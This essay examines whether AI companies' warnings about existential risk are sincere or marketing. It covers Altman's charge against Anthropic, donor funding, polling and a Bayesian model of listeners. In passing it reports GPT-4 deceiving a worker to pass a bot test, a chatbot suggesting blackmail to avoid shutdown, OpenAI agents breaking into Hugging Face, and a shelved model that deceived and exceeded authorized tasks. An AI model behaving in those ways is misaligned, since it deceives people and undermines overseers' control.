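This record counts against the industry's boasts more than against its warnings, since crypto's promoters didn't tell customers that their product might kill them. But a warning about AI includes the boast that the technology is or soon will be extremely capable, and the record does bear on that part. Bender complains that AI companies rely on "citations to the future," asking people to judge the product by what it will do later. That complaint was stronger in 2025, when the AI Now Institute could cite a survey in which 76% of AI researchers thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI. People can now judge much of the boast by what AI already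 does, such as the 12-hour coding tasks that METR measured in early 2026, but the warning about extinction still depends on what AI might do later.

Companies have also made real events sound more alarming than they were. OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023 with a system card, a document describing the model's training and failures. One passage described how GPT-4 got a gig worker to solve an online test meant to keep out bots by pretending to have poor eyesight. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) points out that the card left out how the people running the test had prompted the model and intervened. Readers came away thinking the model had done more on its own than it had, and the writer Yuval Noah Harari, among others, repeated the story. The magazine suggests that OpenAI got "the best advertising money can't buy." Carelessness could also explain the omission,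 but readers of such documents still have reason to ask what the humans did.

### Altman's charge against Anthropic

In April 2026 the accusation of marketing came from inside the industry. Anthropic had built a model, Claude Mythos, that it considered too good at finding security flaws in software to release to the public. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* reported that Anthropic instead gave access to a coalition including Apple, Google and Microsoft, so that they could find and patch flaws in their own systems and in widely used open-source software. Altman called this "fear-based marketing," according to Axios' *AI labs don't seem to care that consumers hate them*.

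The Romanian news report *Sam Altman compară modelul Mythos cu aruncarea unei bombe* (HotNews.ro) gives a fuller version of Altman's podcast remarks. He compared Anthropic to someone who announces that he has built a bomb, is about to drop it on you, and will sell you a shelter for $100 million if he accepts you as a customer. Altman said that some people have long wanted to keep AI in the hands of a small group, and that fear is probably the most effective way to justify that.

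Platformer reports that Anthropic gave the coalition $100 million in credits for using Mythos and donated another $4 million to open-source security, so the joke is wrong about which way the money went. But free samples are a common way to win customers, and the coalition's members were some of the richest companies in the world.

Anthropic did not suffer financially for its caution. At the end of May, Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune, it raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion and promised a wide release of Mythos within weeks. Its valuation in February was $380 billion. A cynic will say that Anthropic raised the alarm for commercial gain. But a company that sincerely wanted the worst flaws patched before it sold the model would have followed much the same timetable, and investors might have been impressed by what Mythos could do rather than by the alarm about it.

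The name Mythos has also attracted suspicion. The technology writer Om Malik observes in *The Myth, the Mythos and the Man* (On my Om, 2026) that a mythos, in Greek, was a story people received rather than verified, and he thinks Anthropic wants the public to treat its claims the same way. That suspicion is unfair when applied to the claim that Mythos finds security flaws. Google and Microsoft, which sell competing AI, could run it on their own code and would have had little reason to keep quiet if it had found nothing.

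Altman is an expert on how AI companies market themselves, but he is also Anthropic's chief competitor and gains if customers see its caution as a trick. He also had a personal grievance, as he suggested in the same interview that Anthropic was partly to blame for a recent attack on his home. He conceded that some safety worries are legitimate and that companies will have to release very dangerous models in different ways. Three years earlier, Merchant had accused Altman of the same trick after OpenAI stopped publishing its code, saying its product was too powerful to fall into the wrong hands. Altman's remark is good evidence that AI executives believe fear can sell, but it does little to show that Mythos was harmless.

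### Who hears the warning, and what it costs

A statement against interest is a claim that would harm the speaker's interests if people believed it. Listeners usually give such claims extra credit, because people seldom lie to their own disadvantage. If a carmaker announces that its brakes are failing, drivers should believe it. Warnings from AI executives are harder to classify, because AI companies speak to several audiences at once, and a warning that frightens one may attract another.

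Critics usually assume that the warnings are aimed at investors. Axios notes that calling AI dangerous reinforces the idea that only a few companies can build it safely, which helps those companies raise money. It also quotes Steve Dowling, a former technology executive, who called the warnings part fundraising and "probably a little part ego, too." Still, the pitch works only on investors who hear that AI is powerful and ignore the danger. Someone who expected AI to kill everyone within ten years would have little reason to buy shares. Predictions of mass job losses make a much better pitch, because they imply that AI will soon do work that employers now pay people to do.

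Customers may react differently to a prediction that AI will replace workers. A manager may see lower costs, while the manager's employees see a threat. The general public mostly sees a threat too. In an NBC News poll of 1,000 voters, cited by Axios, only 26% viewed AI positively. In one Missouri city, voters removed half the council over a $6 billion data center, and the project was then blocked. Executives are therefore speaking against their interest when they alarm ordinary voters. They seem to know this, since several AI chief executives privately told Axios that they feared a movement to ban AI by the 2028 election.

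Whether warning regulators helps an AI company depends on the rule that follows. A ban or a long pause would badly hurt the company, but an expensive license could protect a large one, which can pay for lawyers and testing that a start-up cannot afford. This is the worry about regulatory capture. Talk of a dangerous race with China can also help American companies, and the AI Now Institute says that such talk has contributed to increasingly aggressive export controls. An executive at a large AI company who asks for rules that apply only to the biggest developers is harder to accuse of capture than one who wants every developer to hold a license, because those rules burden the executive's own company and spare its smaller rivals.

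Warning about AI's dangers can help a company recruit, even if it doesn't attract customers. AI companies compete fiercely for researchers, and some of the people they want, like Evan Hubinger at Anthropic, take the danger very seriously. A company that dismissed existential risk would have trouble hiring or keeping them. But the researchers' concern is also some evidence that a company's warnings are sincere, since a company full of worried researchers probably has worried managers too.

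Executives' private actions should be more revealing, because they have nobody to impress. *The Clause That Can't Fire* (Herbst, 2026) cites an Axios report that leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies were quietly planning for a public revolt after an AI catastrophe. They thought the most likely catastrophe was a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, or even power and water. They would be unlikely to make such plans if they saw the danger as a sales pitch. But the planning is also self-interested, since the executives were briefing members of Congress in the hope of shaping any rules that follow the first disaster. OpenAI said that its exercises cover a range of scenarios and that it treats none as inevitable.

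### Why people build what they fear

Merchant thought the companies' behavior showed that their warnings were insincere. If you are really worried about a technology, he wrote, you don't attach it to a search engine that billions of people can use, as Microsoft had just done with OpenAI's. Altman answered at the time that releasing early would let OpenAI make its mistakes while the stakes were fairly low. That argument was reasonable in 2023, but it could only justify early releases, and nobody can say that the stakes are low since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

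Amodei's stronger answer, as Axios summarizes it, is that the responsible course is to build the most powerful AI with strong guardrails before less careful competitors build it without them. If somebody is going to build it anyway, a careful company may do more good by taking part than by staying out. Such a company could want everyone to stop but still refuse to stop alone.

The argument that a rival will build advanced AI first would excuse almost any amount of AI development. The AI Now Institute complains that this reasoning lends the race a "veneer of inevitability." Each careful company that joins also speeds up the race and gives the others the same excuse. Anthropic began when Amodei left OpenAI to found a more safety-minded rival, which may have added a competitor to the race.

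Outsiders can test Amodei's answer. A company that builds AI only because others would do so anyway can be expected to welcome a rule that stops everyone, itself included, while one that uses this argument as an excuse can be expected to praise regulation in general but oppose each bill that would slow it down. A few years of lobbying records might show which kind a company is, though its public statements can't.

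### Two delays in the autumn of 2026

Doubters have often said they would take the warnings more seriously if the companies gave something up. Economists call a sacrifice a costly signal when it is large enough that an insincere person would be unlikely to make it. OpenAI and Anthropic each did something in the autumn of 2026 that might qualify.

In September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and had more trouble staying within authorized tasks. OpenAI lost some sales by waiting, but not many, because it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

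A company that did not care about existential risk might also have shelved the assistant. Businesses don't want an assistant that lies to them and exceeds its instructions, and another scandal so soon after Hugging Face would have been expensive. The decision suggests that OpenAI runs real tests and sometimes acts on the results, but it is much weaker evidence that Altman believes his own warnings about losing control of the future.

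Anthropic's delay is harder to explain as ordinary quality control. On November 30, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei announced that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. He said no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

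The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that Kokotajlo leads, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Critics can fairly conclude that the delay does almost nothing for public safety. But a costly signal is evidence of sincerity because the sender gives something up, whatever the signal achieves. For example, a hunger striker who fails to change the law has still shown that he is sincere.

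How much Anthropic is giving up is unclear. Smaller-scale research continues, so its computers need not sit idle, and Amodei chose the length of the delay and can end it when he likes. The pause on releases may cost more, because Anthropic cannot sell the general public a model it withholds. But it withheld Mythos in April and still raised a record sum in May. Delays also please the regulators and recruits Anthropic wants to impress. The two steps are moderate evidence that Amodei means what he says. A promise he could not take back, or a veto held by outsiders, would be stronger evidence.

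### Warners with nothing to sell

A person who trusts no AI company can set aside the companies' warnings and still find others. Hinton left Google in 2023 and has warned about AI ever since, and Bengio is a university professor. Coxon gave up a job at Anthropic. Many less famous researchers are also worried, although not as much. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) cites a survey in which the median machine learning researcher put a 5% chance on human-level AI leading to an outcome such as extinction. Some of those researchers work in the industry, and 5% is far from a prediction of doom, but it is a strikingly high estimate for people to give about their own field.

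The AI Now Institute extends its criticism to these people, citing Hinton in particular. It says that those most vocal about existential risk have done as much as anyone to speed up the industry, because they draw attention to the systems they want to restrain. This criticism concerns the effects of their warnings rather than their motives. It may be correct, but a warning's benefit to the industry is not a reason to doubt it.

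It is also unclear whether the warnings drove the investment. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) offers the simpler explanation that ChatGPT attracted the money and interest, and that faster development then made more people worry. Global investment in AI reached $252.3 billion in 2024, according to figures Bender quotes. By then, investors had a popular product to back and had little need for warnings about extinction to persuade them.

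A company with a financial interest in warning about a danger may still be right about it. Its interest can justify giving the warning no weight, which leaves listeners with whatever they had reason to believe before they heard it. If a locksmith who sells locks says yours is easy to pick, you might sensibly ignore him, but you would be foolish to conclude that your lock is sound. To treat a company's warning as a sign of safety, listeners would have to think that companies warn more when there is less to fear.

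### Whether extinction talk distracts from present harms

Critics who call the warnings marketing usually also say that they distract from AI's present harms. In Marketplace's *Do we have an AI hype problem?*, Bender calls the rhetoric of doom "a large distraction and a sales technique." She and Hanna argue in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* that AI already contributes to wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, wage theft and discrimination in housing and health care, while corporate laboratories direct regulators toward imaginary disasters. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to Nature's editors, recounts that they made a similar argument in 2023, urging people to stop talking about tomorrow's doomsday when AI poses risks today. If the charge is true, companies have a motive to talk about extinction even when it brings in no customers,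 because it keeps regulators away from the products they sell now.

Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether this happens among ordinary people. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants, 9,300 American and 1,500 British. Some participants read five news headlines, with short opening texts, about AI as a threat to humanity's survival. Others read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that they differed in content but not in tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

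The doomsday headlines made people more inclined to think AI capable of existential harm, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They didn't lower ratings of AI's capacity for immediate harm, which if anything rose, by 0.18 points in the first experiment and 0.12 in the third, although the 0.12 increase could be due to chance after correcting for the number of tests. In every group, people thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

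The second experiment gave some evidence of distraction. People who had read the doomsday headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that just missed statistical significance after correction. The third experiment was larger and had each person rate every outcome instead of one, and it found no such drop. Hoes and Gilardi conclude that they found no consistent evidence of distraction, which is more cautious than the title of their paper. They were probably not hoping for a result that favored the doomsayers. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* notes that Hoes announced the findings with a dismissive reference to "sci-fi doom."

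The experiments also give a little support to the charge that the warnings are marketing, since a few headlines about extinction made AI seem slightly more powerful, at least as a threat. This doesn't show that such headlines make people more likely to buy AI products.

Participants read five headlines once, which is different from hearing about extinction for years. They could also raise one rating without lowering another, whereas legislators have limited time and funders have limited money. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this point, saying the study counts against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to institutional agendas, funding and regulators' attention. Bender and Hanna's complaint was mainly about regulators, so the experiments test a related claim more than theirs.

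There is less evidence about institutions. Hanna's example is Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, who in late 2023 asked the participants in a forum on AI for their "probability of doom." She thinks this was the wrong question when people were already using AI to make pornography of children and to choose targets in Gaza. But this forum was the eighth of nine, and earlier ones had covered jobs, elections, privacy and copyright. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* accepts that technology executives can divert attention from present harms when they resist regulation and offer to regulate themselves, but they can do that without mentioning extinction.

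## The view that fear of AI has been manufactured

Critics on the left who call AI warnings marketing blame AI companies for the public's fear, while David Sacks blames donors. In November 2025, while he was President Trump's adviser on AI, Sacks wrote on X that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of effective altruist billionaires had paid to make Americans distrust AI. He cited polling in which 83% of people in China thought that AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39% in the United States, and attributed the gap to "propaganda money," as Roytburg reported.

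Sacks relied on Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who has mapped hundreds of groups concerned with existential risk from AI. She traces much of their money to four men: Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook; Jaan Tallinn of Skype; Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency Ethereum; and Sam Bankman-Fried, who was convicted of fraud. She concludes that the movement is organized from the top down. In Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, she complains that reporters quote predictions of catastrophe without mentioning who funds the people making them. She wants reporters to ask who is giving each warning, which ideas shaped it and who pays. Those are good questions, and they apply equally to people who say AI is safe.

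The accusation draws on an older theory about reform movements, which economists illustrated with the American ban on alcohol in the 1920s. Baptists supported the ban because they thought drink was ruining society, and bootleggers gained from it because they sold drink illegally. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023) applied the theory to AI in *Why AI Will Save the World*. In his version, the Baptists sincerely believe AI is dangerous, and the bootleggers are chief executives who will make more money if regulation shuts out start-ups and free, open-source rivals. He thinks the bootleggers usually win. As an example, he says reformers wanted the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 to deal with banks that were too big to fail, and those banks are now much larger.

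This theory is about who gains from a rule, and Andreessen accepts that the Baptists could be right about the danger and still provide cover for the bootleggers. He therefore argues separately that AI will not decide to kill anyone, because it is no more alive than a toaster. But software can do serious damage without being alive, as the break-in at Hugging Face showed three years later.

### Sacks against Anthropic

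A month before he attacked the donors, Sacks had accused Anthropic of being a bootlegger. He was responding to *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, a speech by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2025). Clark compared humanity to a child who sees shapes in a dark bedroom. The child turns on the light and finds a pile of clothes on a chair, but Clark said that people who look closely at AI find "true creatures." He said he was deeply afraid, partly because AI had begun to help build its successors.

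Sacks replied that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering." *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) reported that Sacks also held the company "principally responsible" for a frenzy of state regulation that was hurting start-ups. The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* reported that Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic agreed with the administration on many things.

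Sacks could find some support in the speech. Clark said that insiders should tell far more people what worries them, and that a public crisis gives policymakers "air cover for more ambitious things." But he also urged the public to force AI companies, including his own, to publish data on jobs, children's safety and AI systems that pursue the wrong goals, which seems an unlikely way to protect Anthropic from competition.

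Anthropic gave a fuller answer a week later in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (Amodei, 2025). Amodei pointed to SB 53, a California law that makes the largest developers publish their safety protocols. The law exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million, and Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption. Amodei added that tens of thousands of start-ups were working with Anthropic, so harming them would make no sense.

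The exemption is a good reply to the charge that Anthropic used SB 53 to crush small rivals, but it does not answer Sacks's other complaint, that each state will write different rules. Amodei also preferred a single national standard, but he opposed a proposal to block state AI laws for ten years because it put nothing in their place. The Senate rejected that proposal 99 to 1. If nearly every senator wanted to let states regulate AI, Anthropic is unlikely to have been the main cause of the states' enthusiasm for doing so.

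Reed Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, called the accusation "a convenient line for the accelerationists," people who want AI to advance as fast as possible. Elon Musk sided with Sacks at the time, but eleven months later he endorsed Amodei's essay on slowing down.

### What the donors paid for

Effective altruist donors do fund much of the work on AI safety, though the published totals need careful reading. Roytburg puts the total at more than $1 billion. In *The AI Doc's Falsehoods And False Balance* (2026) and earlier articles for Techdirt, Weiss-Blatt describes what she calls a well-oiled machine, and in 2024 she put its funding at $1.6 billion. About $665 million of that is one gift of cryptocurrency to the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety charity, counted in full whether or not the institute has spent it. About $780 million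 more is grants from Open Philanthropy, Moskovitz's main vehicle for giving, now called Coefficient Giving. Some of those grants are listed under global catastrophic risks, a term that usually includes pandemics.

Most of the money was not meant to frighten the public. Open Philanthropy paid for technical research, including some at OpenAI and Anthropic, and for the salaries of AI fellows in Congress and federal departments. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026) reports that the donors focused for a decade on persuading elite institutions, and that courting the public through social media is a change of strategy. A critic can fairly object to how much influence one group of donors has over the officials who write AI policy, but that is a different complaint from saying that the donors brainwashed voters.

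Some of the money went toward reaching the public. Weiss-Blatt found that Open Philanthropy gave $7.5 million to Kurzgesagt, a popular science channel on YouTube, and $4.3 million to another channel, Rational Animations. The Future of Life Institute gave the Center for Humane Technology $500,000, partly for "messaging cohesion" among people worried about existential risk. More recently, safety groups have started paying influencers. One of them, ControlAI, drew about 8,000 views in total for the videos on its own channel in 2025 and early 2026, but a single video it paid another YouTube channel to make drew 1.6 million. The Future of Life Institute plans to spend $100,000 a month, according to its application form for video makers.

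Some of these videos exaggerate. Drew Spartz, who runs a YouTube channel about AI safety, told an audience of video makers about a video of his that had flopped. It described an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested it might use blackmail to avoid being shut down. He changed "blackmail" in the title to "murder," based on a detail deep in the research paper, and the video reached 10 million views. Weiss-Blatt criticizes the documentary *The AI Doc* for letting an interviewee claim that the model had learned blackmail "on its own." Anthropic's researchers had pushed the model hard and tried hundreds of prompts to get that behavior.

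Donors also support journalism. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism gives grants to reporters who cover AI. *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch*, a hostile article in the newsletter The Dossier, calls this an influence operation. The funded articles disclose the grants in a line at the end. Tarbell also publishes Transformer, where Dan Kagan-Kans accused the left of ignoring AI, and readers can fairly consider that when they weigh his argument. But a grant shows only who paid for a story, and to show that the money distorted it, a critic would have to find errors or compare it with stories on the same subject by reporters without grants.

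### How caution became "woke" and "doomer"

Part of the American right came to see AI safety as a left-wing cause, mostly because of the people involved. Nolan (2025) reports in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* that Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, complained that effective altruists and the "AI safety industrial complex" had traditionally sided with the left and were angry at losing influence. Amodei had once likened Trump to a "feudal warlord." When the investor Reid Hoffman defended Anthropic, Sacks called him the leading funder of "lawfare and dirty tricks" against the president.

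Sacks also accused Anthropic of making "woke AI," as 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke* reported. That complaint is about how a chatbot talks about politics, not whether AI could escape human control. Amodei responded by citing a study by the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, that found Anthropic's main model less politically biased than most of its rivals' models. The two complaints are easy to confuse because social media companies had long used the word "safety" for removing posts, which many conservatives regard as censorship.

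The journalist Jasmine Sun thinks Sacks and Andreessen have succeeded in tying AI safety to "woke" identity politics in Washington. She said this in an interview with 80,000 Hours, an effective altruist career advice organization (*Jasmine Sun on what the people building AI really believe*, 2026). The label does not fit Steve Bannon or the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck well, since both signed a declaration calling for humans to stay in charge of AI.

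In Silicon Valley the more damaging word is "doomer." Sun calls it the industry's lowest-status label, implying a timid pessimist who would have stopped the Industrial Revolution. Prestige goes to start-ups with slogans like "Cheat on everything." She thinks this steers talented young people into making AI more capable rather than safer, though Geoffrey Hinton and other pioneers have partly protected technical safety research from the stigma by speaking up. An engineer who admits to being frightened may therefore lose standing with colleagues. Sacks's account of people paid to be afraid leaves out this social pressure to seem unafraid.

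### Whether the fear followed the money

If campaigners manufactured the fear, pollsters outside the campaign should find less of it. The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, a think tank that favors caution, had YouGov poll 1,001 American voters in July 2023. Axios' *Exclusive poll* reports that 62% were mostly or somewhat concerned about AI and 21% were excited. About two weeks later, the Pew Research Center asked a similar question and found 52% more concerned than excited and 10% more excited than concerned. Pew also let people say they felt both equally, which probably explains why both of its figures are lower. Concerned people outnumbered excited ones by about three to one in the institute's poll and about five to one in Pew's, so the institute does not seem to have inflated the general worry.

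The institute's results on catastrophe deserve more suspicion. Three in four voters agreed that AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race, and 86% agreed that it could accidentally cause a catastrophe, but people can agree that something could happen without worrying much about it. When Monmouth University asked in January 2023 how worried people were about AI threatening the human race's existence, 55% said they were very or somewhat worried, which is well below three in four but still a majority.

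Monmouth had asked about the same fear in 2015, and 44% of respondents said they were worried. Open Philanthropy made AI safety a priority only in 2016, so much of the public was worried before most of the funding arrived.

If a campaign had manufactured the fear, concern should also have risen and fallen with the campaign's spending. In Pew's surveys, the share of Americans more concerned than excited was 37% in 2021, 38% in December 2022 and 52% in August 2023. ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022, and two widely reported open letters about the dangers of AI followed in the spring, one of them from the Future of Life Institute. Either ChatGPT or the campaign could explain the jump in 2023. But by 2025 Pew's figure was 50%, although donors had kept giving. Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, more than doubled the money it directed to AI safety between 2024 and 2025.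 This result does not support Sacks's view, though the test is rough because most safety grants do not pay for publicity.

A bigger problem with his account is that the public mostly fears things other than extinction, the donors' main concern. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans who work on AI safety, found that people rank existential risk lowest among their worries about AI, behind job losses and damage to human relationships. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), which tested messages on 1,063 people, found that existential risk was the weakest theme in every demographic group and that jobs and children were the strongest. People trying to mobilize the public against AI had reason to hope for a different result. Even Weiss-Blatt, in a post listed in Reletter's *AI PANIC*, writes that the extinction story "failed to resonate" with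 the public, which is hard to reconcile with her view that the campaign explains what people fear.

This evidence will be harder to use in future because campaigners may have caused some of the later worry about jobs. They have learned that warnings about extinction do not persuade people, and are turning to warnings about jobs and children.

Experiments, including Hoes and Gilardi's with doomsday headlines, suggest that messages have a small effect. In UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang gave people forecasts of when transformative AI would arrive, ranging from 2026 to 2060. Those who read the earlier dates were only slightly more worried. Years of repetition might have a larger effect, but neither experiment suggests that a few million dollars' worth of videos could frighten a contented public.

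Sacks's comparison with China is weak evidence too, because the two countries differ in much more than their exposure to effective altruists. Sun, who spent weeks interviewing people in China, found more pragmatism than enthusiasm. The Communist Party champions AI, protesting is risky, and people who refuse to use AI expect to lose their jobs to people who do. Workers also have some protection, since a Beijing court ruled that replacing an employee with AI is not a valid reason for dismissal. People also have less reason to fear a technology if they expect their government to control it. A KPMG study covering 17 countries found that 86% of people in China had confidence in their government's ability to regulate AI, compared with 49% in the United States and 47% in Japan, where the low figure is hard to attribute to American donors.

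### Fears that nobody had to fund

In his own essay, Andreessen suggests that the fear has an older source. He traces the idea that our inventions will turn on us from the Greek myth of Prometheus through *Frankenstein* to the *Terminator* films. Benj Edwards, who covers AI for Ars Technica, similarly told Weiss-Blatt that people have grown up watching AI take over the world on screen. The 44% in Monmouth's 2015 poll may reflect the influence of films more than that of any philanthropist.

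News outlets have a commercial reason to print frightening stories, even without a grant to do so. Freethink reports that a Guardian writer said his article on AI's worst-case scenarios had drawn five times as many readers as the one on its best cases.

Fear that AI will take jobs has obvious causes. AI executives keep predicting that their products will replace people, and Sun says that for five years the leading companies chose messages that emphasized risk to attract researchers and investors. Those statements are still public, so reassurance now looks like a reversal. The fear extends beyond the United States to Britain, where most people expect AI to destroy more jobs than it creates, according to a King's College London survey described in Computing's *UK public gripped by fear over AI's impact on jobs*.

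Data centers alarm people for local reasons, such as electricity bills, noise and water use. Some of this alarm rests on bad figures. Weiss-Blatt notes that the journalist Karen Hao had to correct a book's water-use figure, which was off by a factor of 4,500. But Weiss-Blatt lists Hao among the critics concerned with AI ethics, not among the doomers, and the mistake spread without help from the donors whom Sacks blames.

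A milder version of Sacks's theory is more plausible. Oliver Habryka, who runs the rationalist forum LessWrong, boasted in 2024 that its ideas had heavily influenced the leaders of at least four of the five biggest AI companies. If he is right, a small movement helped to frighten the executives, who then frightened everyone else. But executives could have picked up those ideas from free posts on a forum, and some did so long before the large grants, so the movement could have been influential without buying anyone's opinion.

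### The industry's own spending

Companies and investors who want fewer restrictions on AI spend heavily as well. Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections), started in August 2025 with more than $100 million. Its first backers included Andreessen's firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Meta has funded its own super PACs, and Sacks launched one after leaving the White House. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favor AI regulation.

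Leading the Future's initial funding would cover the Future of Life Institute's planned video grants for more than 80 years. This comparison understates the safety groups' total spending, since Coefficient Giving alone made roughly $400 million in AI safety grants in 2025. But most of those grants pay for research and institutions, whereas Leading the Future is a super PAC set up to win elections.

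Clark had made the opposite accusation to Sacks's in the speech that started their quarrel, saying that some people were spending "tremendous amounts of money" to convince the public that AI is just a tool. If money could easily manufacture beliefs about AI, the industry's spending should have calmed Americans by now, yet most still want the government to regulate AI. This does not prove that the industry's persuasion has failed, because super PACs try to change who holds office more than what people think of chatbots. But anyone who thinks that donors created the fear needs to explain why richer companies, whose products more than a billion people use, have been unable to dispel it.

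Andreessen's categories apply equally well to his own side. Some opponents of regulation sincerely believe it will slow down cures for disease, and others own shares in the companies it would restrict. Andreessen and Sacks are venture capitalists, and may well be both Baptists and bootleggers.

### What would count against the theory

Sacks's theory explains an opponent's belief by its motive, as does the claim that the left denies AI's power out of dislike for technology leaders. Such explanations are sometimes correct, but there must be some way to show when they are wrong. Andreessen asks of existential risk, "What would falsify the hypothesis?", but his own account of the people who believe in it is also hard to falsify. He says that those who build AI and warn about it are claiming credit for the importance of their work, that professional safety researchers are "paid to be doomers,"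 and that others resemble members of California's cults. Together, these explanations cover people who profit from AI, people who are paid to worry about it and people who worry without being paid, so Andreessen would not have to take anyone's warning at face value.

Sacks responds similarly to conservatives who worry about AI. He has described Humans First, an AI safety group with conservative members, as a scheme by effective altruists to turn the right against the industry. Anyone who treats conservative support for AI safety as proof of infiltration can never count it as evidence that the fear is genuine.

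Stop AI, whose members chained the doors of OpenAI's offices shut, is a problem for the theory because it has none of the funding Weiss-Blatt finds elsewhere in the movement. She describes it as a loose group of volunteers, and one of its founders delivered food for DoorDash. Its members took their ideas from the wider movement, so they are not evidence that the fear arose independently, but they do show that people can hold it intensely at their own expense.

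A better test of Sacks's theory is coming. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of OpenAI and Anthropic signed a statement urging the White House to slow their companies down, according to Pirate Wires (2026), a magazine critical of effective altruism. Many of them will become rich when the companies sell shares to the public, and the magazine expects well over $100 billion to become available for philanthropy. Much of that money may pay for warnings about extinction. If the public's fear of extinction then rises faster than its other worries about AI, Sacks will have better evidence than he has now. He should give up the theory if extinction still ranks last among those worries.

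## How to tell motivated reasoning from reasonable distrust

Two people watch an interview in which the head of an AI company warns that humans could lose control of AI. Beforehand, both thought such a disaster was possible but unlikely. Afterward, one is more worried and the other is less. One of them may be biased, but both may also have reasoned correctly from different opinions of the speaker.

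Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, helps to separate these cases. It is easiest to use with odds. A 20% chance is the same as odds of 1 to 4, because there is one chance that the claim is true for every four that it is false. The rule is:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. For a warning, it is the chance that the speaker would give the warning if the danger were severe, divided by the chance that he would give it if the danger were not severe.

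Suppose that three listeners, Anna, Ben and Clara, each think there is a 20% chance that the danger of losing control of AI is severe. Anna considers the executive well informed and fairly honest. She thinks there is an 80% chance he would warn the public if the danger were severe, and a 20% chance if it were not. Her likelihood ratio is therefore 4, so his warning moves her odds that the danger is severe from 1:4 to 1:1, a probability of 50%.

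Ben thinks the executive warns people to sell AI, so he puts the chance of a warning at 0.8 whether or not the danger is severe. His likelihood ratio is 1, so his belief stays at 20%. Clara thinks a company with a dangerous product would keep quiet for fear of a ban, while one with a disappointing product would try to make it sound dangerous. She puts the chance of a warning at 0.3 if the danger is severe and 0.6 if it is not. Her likelihood ratio is one half, so her odds fall to 1 to 8 and her belief drops to 11%.

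Most people who distrust the industry probably fall between Anna and Ben. A fourth listener, Omar, thinks marketing accounts for many warnings but that a real danger would produce a few more. Suppose he puts the chance of a warning at 0.8 if the danger is real and 0.6 if it isn't. Hearing one then raises his belief in the danger only to 25%. Suspecting a sales pitch therefore makes a warning weaker evidence of danger, but a listener needs a theory like Clara's to count it as evidence against danger.

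| Listener | Chance of a warning if the danger is severe | Chance of a warning if it is not | Likelihood ratio | Belief after a warning | Belief after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 0.8 | 0.2 | 4 | 50% | 6% |
| Omar | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.33 | 25% | 11% |
| Ben | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 | 20% | 20% |
| Clara | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 11% | 30% |

### Why silence has to count as well

If Clara's theory makes her calmer when the executive warns of danger, it must also make her more worried when he says nothing. If he warns with a probability of 0.3 when the danger is severe, he stays silent with a probability of 0.7, compared with 0.4 when the danger is not severe. His silence therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1.75, which should raise her belief that the danger is severe from 20% to 30%.

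The same holds for any numbers. The chances of a warning and of silence add up to one, so if severe danger makes a warning less likely, it must make silence more likely. A person's starting belief is also the average of the beliefs they would hold after each possible outcome, weighted by how likely they think each outcome is. Clara expects a warning 54% of the time, which would put her belief at 11%, and silence 46% of the time, which would put it at 30%. The weighted average is about 20%, her starting belief. An average cannot be higher than every number in it, so a warning and silence cannot both lower her belief that the danger is severe.

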